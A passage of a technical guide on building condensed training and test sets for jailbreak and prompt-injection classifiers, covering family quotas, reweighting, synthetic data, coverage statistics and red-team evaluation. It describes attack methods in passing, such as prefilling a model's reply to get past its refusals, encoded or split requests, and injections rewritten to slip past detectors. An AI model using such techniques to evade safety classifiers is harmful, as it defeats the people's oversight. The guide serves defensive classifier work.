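A team that has tagged its attack families can give a rare one a quota, which is a minimum number of places in the condensed set. A random draw has a 37 percent chance of leaving out the rare family entirely, and reserving 30 places for it reduces that chance to zero.

### Setting a quota

Suppose the condensed set of 1,000 prompts has 400 places for attacks and the team chooses a minimum of 30 per family:

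1. Keep every prompt from families with fewer than 30.
2. Reserve 30 places for each family whose proportional share would be smaller than that.
3. Divide the remaining places among the other families according to size.
4. Select prompts within each family.

Random choice is a sensible default for the last step, because keeping the hardest examples of each group gave worse results in the image experiments with known groups. The team should still spread its selection across the family's requests and templates. If the rare family's 100 prompts come from four templates, the team can take seven or eight from each. A prompt that combines several techniques should count towards the rarest one.

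The minimum for each family should come from its learning curve, which plots recall against the number of the family's prompts in training. But many small families can fill the set. Twenty families with 30 places each need 600, more than all the attack places in the example. It is usually better to enlarge the set. With 600 places for rare families, 400 for common attacks and 1,500 for safe prompts, it has 2,500 prompts, which is still a fortyfold reduction and keeps the same ratio of safe prompts to attacks.

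Many teams cap the large categories instead. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a pool of 116,956 samples, 50,000 of them from a single source of software vulnerability descriptions. The team kept at most 5,000 samples per subcategory and added synthetic examples to the small ones. A cap alone does little for a very small family. If the 40,000 attacks in the example consist of families of 30,000, 9,900 and 100, a cap of 5,000 per family leaves 10,100 attacks. Cutting those proportionally to 400 then gives the rare family four places.

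The choice of which groups to balance also matters. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on 811,897 samples, balanced across nine types of risk to limit the large categories and keep the sparse ones. These types are harm topics, so balancing them doesn't protect rare attack families. A quota also has to hold in the final set. AgentDoG 1.5 balanced its categories before the influence ranking, which could then unbalance them again.

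### Thinning only the common examples

Fraud detection has a related practice, which is to keep every example of the rare class and remove only common ones. Mohanty, Rustandi and Sheibani (2026), in *CRISP*, tested it on a table of about 25 million financial transactions, 1.9 percent of them fraudulent. Their method decides which legitimate transactions to keep:

1. A preliminary model estimates the probability $p$ that each legitimate transaction is fraudulent.
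2. The program turns this into a score, $2p - p^2$, and sorts the transactions into ten equally large bands.
3. Each band gets places in proportion to its average score, and the program draws transactions from it at random.
4. During training, each transaction drawn gets a weight to make up for the similar ones that the program left out.

After CRISP removed 95 percent of the legitimate transactions, about 1.7 million rows remained. A model trained on them reached 99.7 percent of the average precision achieved with the full data. Average precision measures the share of alarms that are correct across all levels of recall. Random thinning reached 94.2 percent, and coverage-centric selection (CCS) reached 94.1 percent. CRISP also performed best at every size on a public advertising dataset. Results on a smaller set of synthetic fraud data were mixed, and one run at a 99 percent reduction performed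 very poorly.

All the methods in this comparison kept every fraudulent transaction, so the experiment shows how to thin a common class but doesn't measure the benefit of keeping every example of a rare one.

A safety team can't copy the rule directly, because 40,000 attacks won't fit into 1,000 places. It can instead apply the rule to families of attacks, keeping every example from the smallest families and only some from the rest.

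CRISP's scores could also help choose the safe prompts. A safe prompt that the preliminary model gives a 50 percent chance of being unsafe scores 0.75, and one with a 1 percent chance scores 0.02. A band of prompts like the first would get about 38 times as many places as a band like the second. High-scoring safe prompts are useful in training because they are the most likely to cause false alarms. But attacks wrongly labelled safe also score high, so a person should read the top band before it is added to the training set.

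### Giving more places to families the classifier misses

Dividing places by size ignores how well the classifier already detects each family. DRoP, the class-aware method from Vysogorets and colleagues, instead keeps a fraction of each class that is proportional to a preliminary model's error rate on it. If attack families take the place of classes, the fraction of family $k$ to keep is

$$d_k = d \, \frac{1 - r_k}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k (1 - r_k)\frac{N_k}{N}$$

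where $d$ is the fraction of all attacks to keep, $r_k$ is the recall on the family, $N_k$ is its size and $N$ is the number of attacks. Dividing by $Z$ makes the places add up to the budget.

The error rates are a substitute for a quantity that is hard to measure in a neural network. Vysogorets and colleagues proved that, in their example with two classes of numbers, the model makes equally many errors on both when the class with twice the spread has twice as many training examples. Using the two error rates instead of the spreads gives a ratio of 2.5, which is close to 2.

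The table applies the formula to three families and 400 places. The recall figures are invented.

| | Large family | Medium family | Rare family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the pool | 30,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Recall of the preliminary model | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Size × error rate | 600 | 990 | 40 |
| Places by size | 300 | 99 | 1 |
| Places under DRoP | 147 | 243 | 10 |
| Minimum of 30, the rest by size | 278 | 92 | 30 |
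| Minimum of 30, the rest under DRoP | 140 | 230 | 30 |

The products in the third row add up to 1,630, so the rare family gets 40/1,630 of the 400 places, or about ten. That is ten times its proportional share, but the medium family gains far more places. Even if the preliminary model missed every attack in the rare family, DRoP would give the family only 24 places, because the formula also depends on family size. If the model caught them all, the family would get none. DRoP therefore works best with a minimum, as in the last row.

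With a larger budget, the formula can assign a family more places than it has prompts. At 8,000 attack places, the rare family's share is 196, but it has only 100 prompts. The algorithm keeps all 100 and divides the 96 spare places between the other two families in the same 600-to-990 ratio, giving them 2,981 and 4,919 places in total.

Recall is hard to measure accurately for a small family because few prompts can be held out. If the preliminary model catches six out of ten held-out prompts, the true recall could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, and the family's allocation could range from 18 places down to 3. With 50 held-out prompts and the same measured recall, the range narrows to between 6 and 13 places, but those 50 prompts are half the family. A fixed minimum avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on measured recall.

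The recall figures also call for caution because they come from a model trained on the whole pool, which includes far more examples of the rare family than a model trained on ten prompts will get. A technique that takes 80 examples to learn could show high recall at this stage and so get very few places.

The families in the table also differ more in size than the image classes in Vysogorets and colleagues' experiments. The largest class in those experiments was at most 20 times the size of the smallest, while the large family in the table is 300 times the size of the rare one.

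### What extra places do to the scores

Giving the rare family 30 of the 1,000 places raises its share of the training data from 0.1 to 3 percent, which changes how the classifier scores anything that resembles that family.

Suppose the family consists of encoded attacks, and the pool also has 900 harmless encoded prompts, mostly from programmers, so that 10 percent of its encoded prompts are attacks. The condensed set has 30 encoded attacks but, after a proportional cut, only nine harmless encoded prompts, so 77 percent of its encoded prompts are attacks. A classifier that can't tell the attacks from the harmless prompts will learn to give all encoded text a score of about 0.77 instead of 0.10, and programmers will have their harmless prompts blocked.

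*TWGuard* (2026), a study of a safety classifier for Taiwan, measured a broader version of this drawback. The team compared training on data with the natural share of unsafe examples, 7.2 percent, to training on a balanced set. The model trained on the natural mix produced fewer false alarms at most levels of recall. Its overall advantage was slight, but it appeared over a wide range of thresholds, so choosing a better threshold for the balanced model would not have removed it.

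But the natural mix isn't always the best choice. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6 percent of the training pairs were harmful, and ordinary fine-tuning worked poorly. The researchers compared six ways of handling the imbalance, including oversampling and weighted losses, and used validation data to pick one for each classifier.

### Recalibrating on natural traffic

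Recalibration adjusts the threshold after training, using data with the mix that the classifier will meet in use. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) makes the same distinction for detecting abuse of AI services: training can give rare classes extra weight, but evaluation needs data in which they really are rare. For a safety classifier, the team can proceed as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 prompts at random from live traffic and score them.
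2. Have people label the prompts that score above the lowest threshold under consideration.
3. Choose the threshold at which the classifier flags the acceptable share of safe prompts, say 3 percent.

If attacks make up 1 percent of traffic and recall is 90 percent, the classifier flags about 390 of the 10,000 prompts at that threshold. A reviewer can read those in a little over three hours. If other software treats the scores as probabilities, the team also has to fit a curve that maps each score to the share of prompts with that score that are attacks.

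A single threshold can't correct a shift that affects only one kind of prompt. If harmless encoded text makes up 0.1 percent of traffic, the sample contains about ten such prompts. The classifier could flag all ten and raise the overall false-positive rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Raising the threshold until these prompts pass would also let through many attacks from other families.

The better remedy is to also reserve places for harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. If the set contains 30 encoded attacks and 30 harmless encoded prompts, the encoding no longer predicts the label. Adjusting the threshold can then correct any remaining general shift.

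### Why weights can undo a quota

CRISP corrects for the changed mix of transactions by weighting errors during training. If a transaction had a probability $\pi$ of selection, its error counts $1/\pi$ times. For example, the error on a transaction with a one-in-20 chance of selection counts 20 times, once for itself and 19 times for similar transactions that were left out. Mohanty and colleagues prove that, for any fixed model, the weighted loss on average equals the loss on the full data.

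The weights are useful if the goal is to imitate training on the full data. In one test, removing them lowered the retained average precision from 99.2 to 97.4 percent. But when a team has deliberately given a rare family extra places, the weights remove the extra influence those places provide.

Suppose the 400 attacks in the condensed set are 30 of the rare family's 100 prompts and 370 of the 39,900 others. Each rare prompt gets a weight of 3.3 and each common one 108. The 30 rare prompts then account for 0.25 percent of the total weight, which matches the family's share of the pool and equals the weight of one average prompt out of the 400.

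The quota still preserves some variety, because 30 different prompts with little weight are better than a single prompt chosen at random. Limiting the weights also keeps part of the protection. CRISP caps them at 20 to make training more stable, which would give the rare prompts 1.3 percent of the weight. For a safety classifier, though, it's simpler to train without these weights and correct the threshold afterwards.

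Weights can also increase a rare family's influence without a quota. *Inference-Layer Security* warns against making them exactly inverse to frequency. A class 10,000 times rarer than ordinary use would get 10,000 times the weight, so a few examples could dominate training. Using the square root of that ratio reduces the weight to 100. Even moderate weights can't add variety. If a random cut leaves only one encoded attack, giving it a weight of 30 mainly makes the classifier more likely to memorise it.

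### Generating more harmful requests

A quota can't help much if a family has only five prompts in the pool. The team can search the logs for more, then try to write new ones.

*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) generated harmful requests to train a small safety classifier with 435 million parameters. The team showed a language model examples from an existing dataset and asked for a new one in a single sentence. Language models usually refuse to do this, so the team began the model's reply with a few words of agreement and let it continue. This raised the success rate from 13 to 97 percent.

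They generated 100,000 requests this way. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the results. They then trained the small classifier on these examples and the original data. The table shows the area under its precision-recall curve, a measure much like average precision.

| Test set | Original data only | With HarmAug |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.787 | 0.879 |
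| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.836 |

Almost all of the gain came from the first two test sets. On WildGuardMix, which comes from the same source as the original training data, the score fell slightly. The average F1 score rose only from 0.727 to 0.736. New requests therefore seem to help most when the test data differs from the original training data.

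The gains also shrank as the synthetic set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 requests, which Lee and colleagues attribute to repetition. A team that wants a small set could generate many candidates and select from them as it would from real prompts.

### New wording or new techniques?

The synthetic requests made the data more varied by one measure: a clustering program found 332 clusters in the combined data and only 65 in the original. But the classifier did badly on CipherChat, a set of harmful requests in encoded form, where it scored below 0.5. The 100,000 new requests added variety in subject and wording, but HarmAug had asked for plain one-sentence requests, which were unlikely to teach the classifier to read a cipher.

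Lee and colleagues then trained the small classifier further on 25 encoded pairs of requests and answers, mixed with ordinary data to preserve what it had learned. Its score on CipherChat rose above 0.9, a gain that 100,000 new requests had not produced, and its score on WildGuardMix stayed above 0.8. The researchers mention no separate encoded pairs for testing, so memorisation may explain part of the gain. Llama Guard 3, a much larger model, still performed poorly after the same training.

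In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried to generate unfamiliar disguises for harmful requests before attackers used them. They trained a model to write these disguises using 600 pairs, each containing a plain harmful request and a rewrite that hid its intent in a scenario. They then trained six more versions of the model in turn, each to stay on the subject of the request while producing text whose embeddings were far from those of earlier versions' text.

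The researchers used the results to teach chat models to refuse, not to train a classifier. They added 3,000 synthetic examples with new disguises to a standard safety dataset and compared them with 3,000 simple rewrites. Two automated attacks, GPTFuzz and ReNeLLM, succeeded every time against a Qwen 2.5 model trained on the standard dataset alone. Adding the simple rewrites lowered GPTFuzz's success rate to 94 percent. Adding the disguised examples lowered it to 10 percent, but ReNeLLM still succeeded 82 percent of the time.

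Synthetic data can sometimes prepare a model for an attack it hasn't seen, probably when the attack resembles one of the generated disguises. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic texts may be less complex and diverse than real malicious instructions.

A team can check what its generator adds by tagging the new prompts with the inventory's attack families. If the generator puts 100 different requests into each of the rare family's four templates, the team gets 400 prompts but still has only four templates. Those prompts can teach the classifier that the harm topic may vary, but they are unlikely to help it recognize a fifth template.

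### Pairing each attack with a safe version

Adding only new attacks makes the false-alarm problem worse, so each should have a harmless counterpart that is as similar as possible. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from images. A language model wrote an instruction for removing whatever made an image unsafe, and an image editor carried it out. Another model then answered yes-or-no questions about the result to check that only the intended details had changed.

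The automatic check rejected 72 percent of the edits, and people rejected 23 percent of the rest, so about one edit in five was usable. The final collection has 1,510 pairs. The team also trained simple classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class and found that adding the edited images improved the classifiers' results on new images.

Text pairs are often easier to make. A script can put a harmless request through the same cipher or into the same template as an attack, so that only the request differs. For 30 encoded attacks, it can produce the 30 safe counterparts that the condensed set needs. These pairs are suitable only if examples are labelled by the request itself, regardless of the cipher or template.

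### A new rule with five examples

Training examples for existing safety rules can also help when a new rule has few of its own. In 2023, before reasoning models that could read a written safety policy were common, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues at Google studied how to teach a classifier a new rule from five examples (*Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*). They searched the existing rules' training data for the 100 examples most similar to the five new ones and added them to the five. They then adjusted about 50,000 numbers attached to the model's input and left its 62 billion parameters unchanged.

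One of their tasks was to judge whether an action was morally acceptable, with each of five moral principles used in turn as the new rule. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five principles when similar examples were found by word overlap.

| Training data for the new rule | Average F1 (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9 |
| 5 examples | 23.4 |
| 5 examples and 100 random ones from other rules | 24.2 |
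| 5 examples and 100 similar ones from other rules | 37.4 |

The random examples made almost no difference, while the similar ones added 14 points. A score of 37 percent is still poor, even for a task with five possible answers. The method worked much better on the simpler task of classifying toxic comments, but the categories in that task overlap heavily, which makes it easier to borrow examples. A new cipher may have no similar examples in the old data.

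### Keep the discarded pool

This method works only if the team still has the old examples. Suppose a new attack appears and 200 prompts in the pool of 100,000 resemble it. A proportional condensed set of 1,000 would contain about two of them, and if the team had deleted the rest of the pool, the other 198 would be gone.

A policy change can also make discarded prompts valuable. If a company decides to block a kind of advice it used to allow, the examples it needs are among the 60,000 prompts it labelled safe, and a proportional cut discards 59,400 of them.

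Storage is rarely a reason to delete prompts left out of the training set, since 100,000 prompts of two kilobytes each take up about 200 megabytes. The team should keep each prompt's source, family tags, label and the policy version behind that label, along with the reason for leaving it out. A prompt left out only because its family was full can be restored immediately, but one with a disputed label needs another review. If privacy rules or licences require deletion, the team should first check whether the prompts to be deleted include the last examples of a family. If they do, it should write synthetic replacements while it can still compare them with the originals.

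## Testing whether the condensed set still covers the attacks

The team can find some gaps in a condensed set before any training by counting prompts and measuring distances. Both checks take minutes, so the team should do them first. The team then has to train and test the classifier to find out whether it learns enough from the remaining examples.

### Checking the data

The team first counts the prompts, requests and templates in each family of the condensed set and compares these with the inventory's counts for the pool. If all 30 of the rare family's prompts come from one of its four templates, the condensed set meets the quota but has lost most of that family's variety. The comparison should also include the harmless prompts in each wrapper.

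These counts cover only the families that the team has tagged, but a distance check needs no tags. For each attack $x$ in the reserved test data, a program finds the nearest unsafe example in the condensed set $S$:

$$d_S(x) = \min_{z \in S_{\text{unsafe}}} d(x, z)$$

The team then measures the same distance for the pool. If it selected the condensed set from the pool, the distance can only stay the same or grow, so the increase is the useful figure. Suppose the median distance rises from 0.20 to 0.28 for the large family and from 0.22 to 0.61 for the rare one. The condensed set then probably contains nothing like the rare attacks. The team should compare medians by family and also read the attacks whose distance grew most, which may reveal groups that nobody has tagged.

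As with duplicate removal, it's better to compare requests with requests and wrappers with wrappers. Even then, distance predicts performance only loosely. In the image experiments on coverage-centric selection, the best small sets were slightly farther from the test images than random sets. A large rise in distance is a good reason to look closer, but a small rise doesn't prove the classifier will catch the attack family.

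### Estimating the attacks outside the inventory

The distance check still relies on attacks that the team has collected. To estimate what it hasn't seen, the team can borrow a method from statistics and ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many animals belong to species that nobody has recorded. *NOVA* (2026), a study of automated discovery, traces the method to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good. It is called the Good–Turing estimate:

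$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of logged attacks and $\Phi_1$ is the number of families that appear exactly once among them. If 12 families appear exactly once in 1,000 logged attacks, about 1.2 percent of attacks come from families that are not in the log.

If we remove one attack from the log at random, the chance that the other 999 include nothing from its family is 12 in 1,000, because 12 of the attacks are the only members of their families. The next attack to arrive has about the same chance of belonging to a family that isn't in the log.

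The estimate is rough because so few families appear only once. If another five families appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.3 to 2.1 percent.

A family seen only once is hardly better covered than one never seen, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to categories with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. The estimated share of attacks from families seen exactly once is $2\Phi_2/n$, where $\Phi_2$ is the number of families seen twice, and here it is 1 percent. Including unseen families, an estimated 2.2 percent of attacks come from families with at most one logged example.

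The team can also estimate how many new families further logging would find. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) describes a formula for this by Good and Toulmin. If the new sample is $t$ times the size of the old one, the expected number is

$$\hat{U} = t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

Suppose three families appear three times each. Another 500 attacks ($t = 0.5$) should then reveal about five new families (6 − 1.25 + 0.375). The formula becomes unstable when the new sample is larger than the old one. A slow rate of discovery can also mislead. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that a discovery curve can level off while some types remain unseen.

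All these estimates assume that the logged attacks are independent draws from a mix that stays the same. *NOVA* states that the Good–Turing estimate applies only to the process currently generating the samples. If attackers invent a new technique next month, today's estimate of 1.2 percent will not account for it.

If the log contains only attacks that the old classifier flagged, the estimate leaves out every attack that classifier misses. Auditing a random sample of traffic avoids this, but if 1 percent of prompts are attacks, the team has to read about 100,000 prompts to find 1,000 attacks. Most teams will have to accept a smaller sample and a wider range for the estimate. They should also count a burst of near-identical prompts from one attacker as a single attack, because 50 copies would make a new family look well established.

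### Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate

To test the training data itself, the team trains the same model on the whole pool, on the condensed set, and on a random set of the same size as the condensed one. Comparing the condensed set with the pool shows how much performance condensing loses. Comparing it with the random set shows whether careful selection improves on random selection enough to justify the effort.

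As with the learning curves, the team sets each classifier's threshold to flag the same share of safe prompts, then compares recall on each attack family. If both classifiers used a threshold of 0.5, the one trained on the condensed set might have higher recall (93 percent, versus 90 percent for the one trained on the pool) only because it flags twice as many safe prompts.

The safe prompts have to come from real traffic, as they do in recalibration. Tehabsim and colleagues studied jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. They set thresholds on 200 curated instructions, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5 percent, but on real user prompts from ToxicChat, a detector called MTK flagged between 12 and 27 percent of harmless prompts, depending on the language model. A sample of 200 is also too small for this test, because a measured rate of 3 percent could be off by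 more than two points. With 10,000 safe prompts, the margin is about 0.3 points.

Many papers report the AUC (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC) instead of recall. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but an attack family can have a high AUC and almost no recall at the chosen threshold.

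Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for attacks from the SAA family against Llama 3, but caught only 0.2 percent of them at the threshold meant to flag 5 percent of safe prompts. For example, if every attack in a family gets the same score and 8 percent of safe prompts score higher, the AUC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5 percent of safe prompts misses all the attacks. On Llama 2, MTK's recall on SAA rose from 11 to 100 percent when the false-positive rate went from 5.4 to 7.6 percent.

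A strict limit on false positives makes the problem worse. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, none of the detectors that read internal signals caught more than 42 percent of attacks on average across the twelve families, although the highest average AUC was 0.962. Before comparing anything, the team should therefore choose the false-positive rate that its product can tolerate.

### Repeating the training

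Chance affects training through the starting weights, the order of the examples and, for a random set, which examples are drawn. Researchers control this randomness with a number called a seed, and the team should repeat each of the three trainings with several seeds.

The repeats are especially important when the training set is small. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on only 694 prompts, which is close to the size of a condensed set. They drew the training prompts three times from the same pool. On a test of injections mixed with harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model averaged 60 percent recall at a 5 percent false-positive rate, but the standard deviation was 37 points, too large for a single run to give a reliable estimate of the detector's recall.

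Tehabsim and colleagues saw even larger swings with MTK, which scores each prompt by comparing it with a bank of reference examples. On one language model, redrawing the bank made recall on SAA vary from 0 to 100 percent on the same test prompts. They also reran the published release about 50 times for each language model. The release's seed had the highest average AUC for three of the models and the second highest for the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why, but the result is a reason to be wary of any single published run.

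Five seeds are a reasonable start. If recall on an attack family has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 2 points. If the standard deviation is 37 points, the standard error is about 17, and the average matters less than the spread. In that case the team should look at every run, then test the exact model it intends to deploy, since users will get the model from a single run.

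### How many test prompts each family needs

Extra seeds don't make up for a small test set. If the classifier's true miss rate on a family is $p$, its chance of catching all $n$ independent test prompts is $(1-p)^n$. When it does catch them all, setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, the highest miss rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence.

| Test prompts, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
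|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Comparing two classifiers takes more prompts than many teams expect. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a team needs about 200 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90 to 80 percent. Detecting a fall to 60 percent takes only about 32 prompts per model, but detecting a fall to 85 percent takes nearly 700.

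Testing both classifiers on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because those on which the classifiers agree drop out of the comparison. If 12 percent of the attacks are caught only by the classifier trained on the pool, and 2 percent only by the one trained on the condensed set, about 110 shared prompts are enough to detect the ten-point fall.

These figures assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence, which fails when many of them share a template. For equal groups of $m$ prompts, the effective number is

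$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results are within a group. With 200 prompts from four templates and a modest $\rho$ of 0.2, the effective number is about 19. Collecting ten more templates would help much more than writing another 200 requests for the old ones.

Testing many families raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 families and a 5 percent significance level for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent even if condensing has done no harm. A stricter level for each family reduces false alarms but needs more prompts. It's often more practical to collect new prompts for any family with a bad result and test it again.

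### Leaving out a family or a whole source

So far, the test attacks come from families in the classifier's training data. The team can also test how well it detects families it wasn't trained on by leaving one family out of training at a time, as in the experiments on jailbreak types. This is called a held-out family test.

When a detector scores almost perfectly, the safe prompts in the test need checking too. Nayan and colleagues' detector of system-prompt extraction caught almost every attack when they left out each attack family. But they drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection, so the test doesn't show whether the detector can also handle a new kind of harmless traffic. It produced no false positives on about 1,000 harmless test cases, but the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

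Holding out an entire dataset is a stricter test of how well a classifier handles new sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin did this with the pool of 18 datasets, using simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of language models. Ordinary cross-validation splits the mixed data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. The AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, which is the fall from 99.6 to 91.2 percent mentioned at the start. With three other language models, the fall ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

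Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others. The table shows the results for the six that have an official test set. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Same dataset in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
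| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (direct injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Fomin attributes this to classifiers partly learning to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Of the 17 datasets left after merging two similar ones, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so for those 11, identifying the dataset also reveals the label. A separate classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the activations was correct 96.6 percent of the time.

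That makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to work as shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions in the activations that best identify the source. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, so none came close to closing the gap.

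Condensing could strengthen this shortcut, because a small set may keep only attacks from one source and only safe prompts from another. The team can check by counting the safe and unsafe examples from each source and training a small classifier to predict each example's source.

Holding out single datasets and holding out whole families reveal different failures. When Fomin held out either AdvBench or HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, and kept the other in training, average accuracy on the two was 71.1 percent. Holding out both at once lowered it to 44.6 percent. For jailbreaks, holding out the whole family instead of one dataset at a time changed accuracy by only one point. A family's average can also hide poor performance on one dataset. With one dataset held out at a time, the classifier caught 91 percent of AdvBench and 43 percent of HarmBench.

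These tests need a new training run for every family and every source, so it helps that a condensed set is faster to train on. Eight families and 18 sources, each with five seeds, make 130 runs. At three minutes each, they take less than seven hours. Fomin adds that the test is too lenient when the datasets were built in similar ways, so a team should choose sources that differ in format and in kind of attack.

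### When the traffic changes but the threshold stays

A classifier in use has to detect new kinds of attack with its old threshold. *Confidently Wrong* reproduces this by setting a threshold for each of three public injection detectors on one clean benchmark and keeping it fixed. At that threshold, the larger of two Prompt-Guard models missed 1 percent of jailbreaks but 69 percent of instructions hidden in documents to hijack a model's task.

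The paper's headline finding is that the detectors assigned 99 to 100 percent confidence to the attacks they missed being safe. This is less surprising given that the thresholds lay between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack had to score below the threshold, which corresponds to at least 97 percent confidence that it was safe.

Calibration error, a common measure of how well scores match the true share of attacks, can hide poor performance on rare attacks, just as average accuracy can. On a test with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, the same Prompt-Guard model had an error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The low overall figure mostly reflects how few attacks there were, since a detector that gave every text a score of zero would have had an error of about 0.07. The team should therefore calculate calibration error separately for each attack family.

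Against two small Qwen models, the injections that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

Akinrele and Gowda show why one new test set isn't enough. A simple model based on word frequencies had the best macro F1 (0.81) on the injections mixed with suspicious-looking harmless prompts. On a test of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, it scored only 0.50, and DeBERTa had the best score, 0.75. If a team compares its condensed set with the pool on a single outside benchmark, the choice of benchmark may determine which one scores higher.

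### Test sets that the team can renew

Any fixed test set gets less useful with time. New attacks appear, and the team adjusts its data and thresholds after each round of results until they suit that particular test. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, describe a way to build replacements with little human work:

1. Take a list of harmful requests. They used 200 from HarmBench.
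2. Run published attack programs on each request, using a few small open models as practice targets.
3. Try every resulting prompt on all the practice targets.
4. Select a test set from the prompts and run it on other models.

When a new attack program or a new model appears, the team adds it and runs the process again.

The tested models are chat models, so success here means a model gave a harmful answer. The table shows the average success rate over ten models not used to build the tests, and the share of the 200 requests in each test set.

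| How the prompts are selected | Attack success | Requests included |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 95% |
| Most successful first | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| Best for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% |
| Best for each request, then most successful | 80.3% | 100% |

Choosing only the most successful prompts drops 45 of the 200 requests. Ranking training data causes the same kind of loss. Reserving one place for each request keeps all 200 and lowers the success rate by only 1.5 points. For a classifier's test set, the team would also reserve places for each attack family.

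If the team selects test prompts that get past the classifier trained on the condensed set, that classifier will do worse than the one trained on the pool because of how the prompts were selected. The team should use other classifiers as targets when selecting prompts, and use neither of its own.

This separation is easy to break by accident. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that publishes standard AI tests, reports that one of its attacks used a Qwen model to write prompts and that a compressed version of the same model was among the systems tested. The effect was small because the attack supplied only about one eleventh of that system's results under attack. According to the benchmark's documentation, an attack's published success rate also may not hold under other conditions, partly because researchers have no standard definition of a successful jailbreak.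 A team should therefore run each attack itself before treating it as a strong test.

### Letting people attack the finished classifier

Even a recent test set contains attacks written without seeing how this classifier responds, whereas a real attacker can see the response and try again. If a classifier catches 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse whatever worked. In *Confidently Wrong*, a program without access to the detectors' internals rewrote injections as innocent-looking prose and raised the detectors' miss rate to close to 100 percent. Fomin cites 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one, and says that holding out datasets doesn't measure robustness to such attacks.

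Red-teaming the finished classifier tests whether the condensed set still covers the attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic red-teamed successive versions of their jailbreak defence. Human testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The team counted a serious vulnerability when a method worked on more than five of the questions, and divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries the testers sent.

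The older system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in it over 695,000 queries. Some attacks split a request into pieces across a longer text, and others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The team responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, and testers then found two vulnerabilities over 226,000 queries. The rate fell by half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries. With only two findings, the new classifier's true rate could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.032, so chance could explain the difference.

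This weakness came from limits on what the classifiers could read, so better training examples alone would probably not have fixed it. A team that finds a family of attacks getting past its classifier should consider whether it has the same problem before adding more data.

The result also depends on who does the testing. For a later version that needs less compute, no one in the bounty programme found a method of getting answers to all eight questions in nearly full detail, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

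The team can test a condensed set by having the same people attack two classifiers, one trained on the pool and one on the condensed set. The attackers spend equal time on each and aren't told which is which. The team then adds the successful attacks to the pool with their tags, so the next test needs new attacks.

### An acceptance test for the running example

Before seeing any results, the team should write down how far it will allow recall to fall. Suppose that, for the 100,000-prompt pool, it allows a drop of at most 3 points in overall recall and at most 10 points in recall on any one family. The condensed set has 600 safe prompts, including 30 encoded ones, and 400 attacks. Of the attacks, 278 come from a large family, 92 from a medium one and 30 from the rare family, which consists of encoded attacks.

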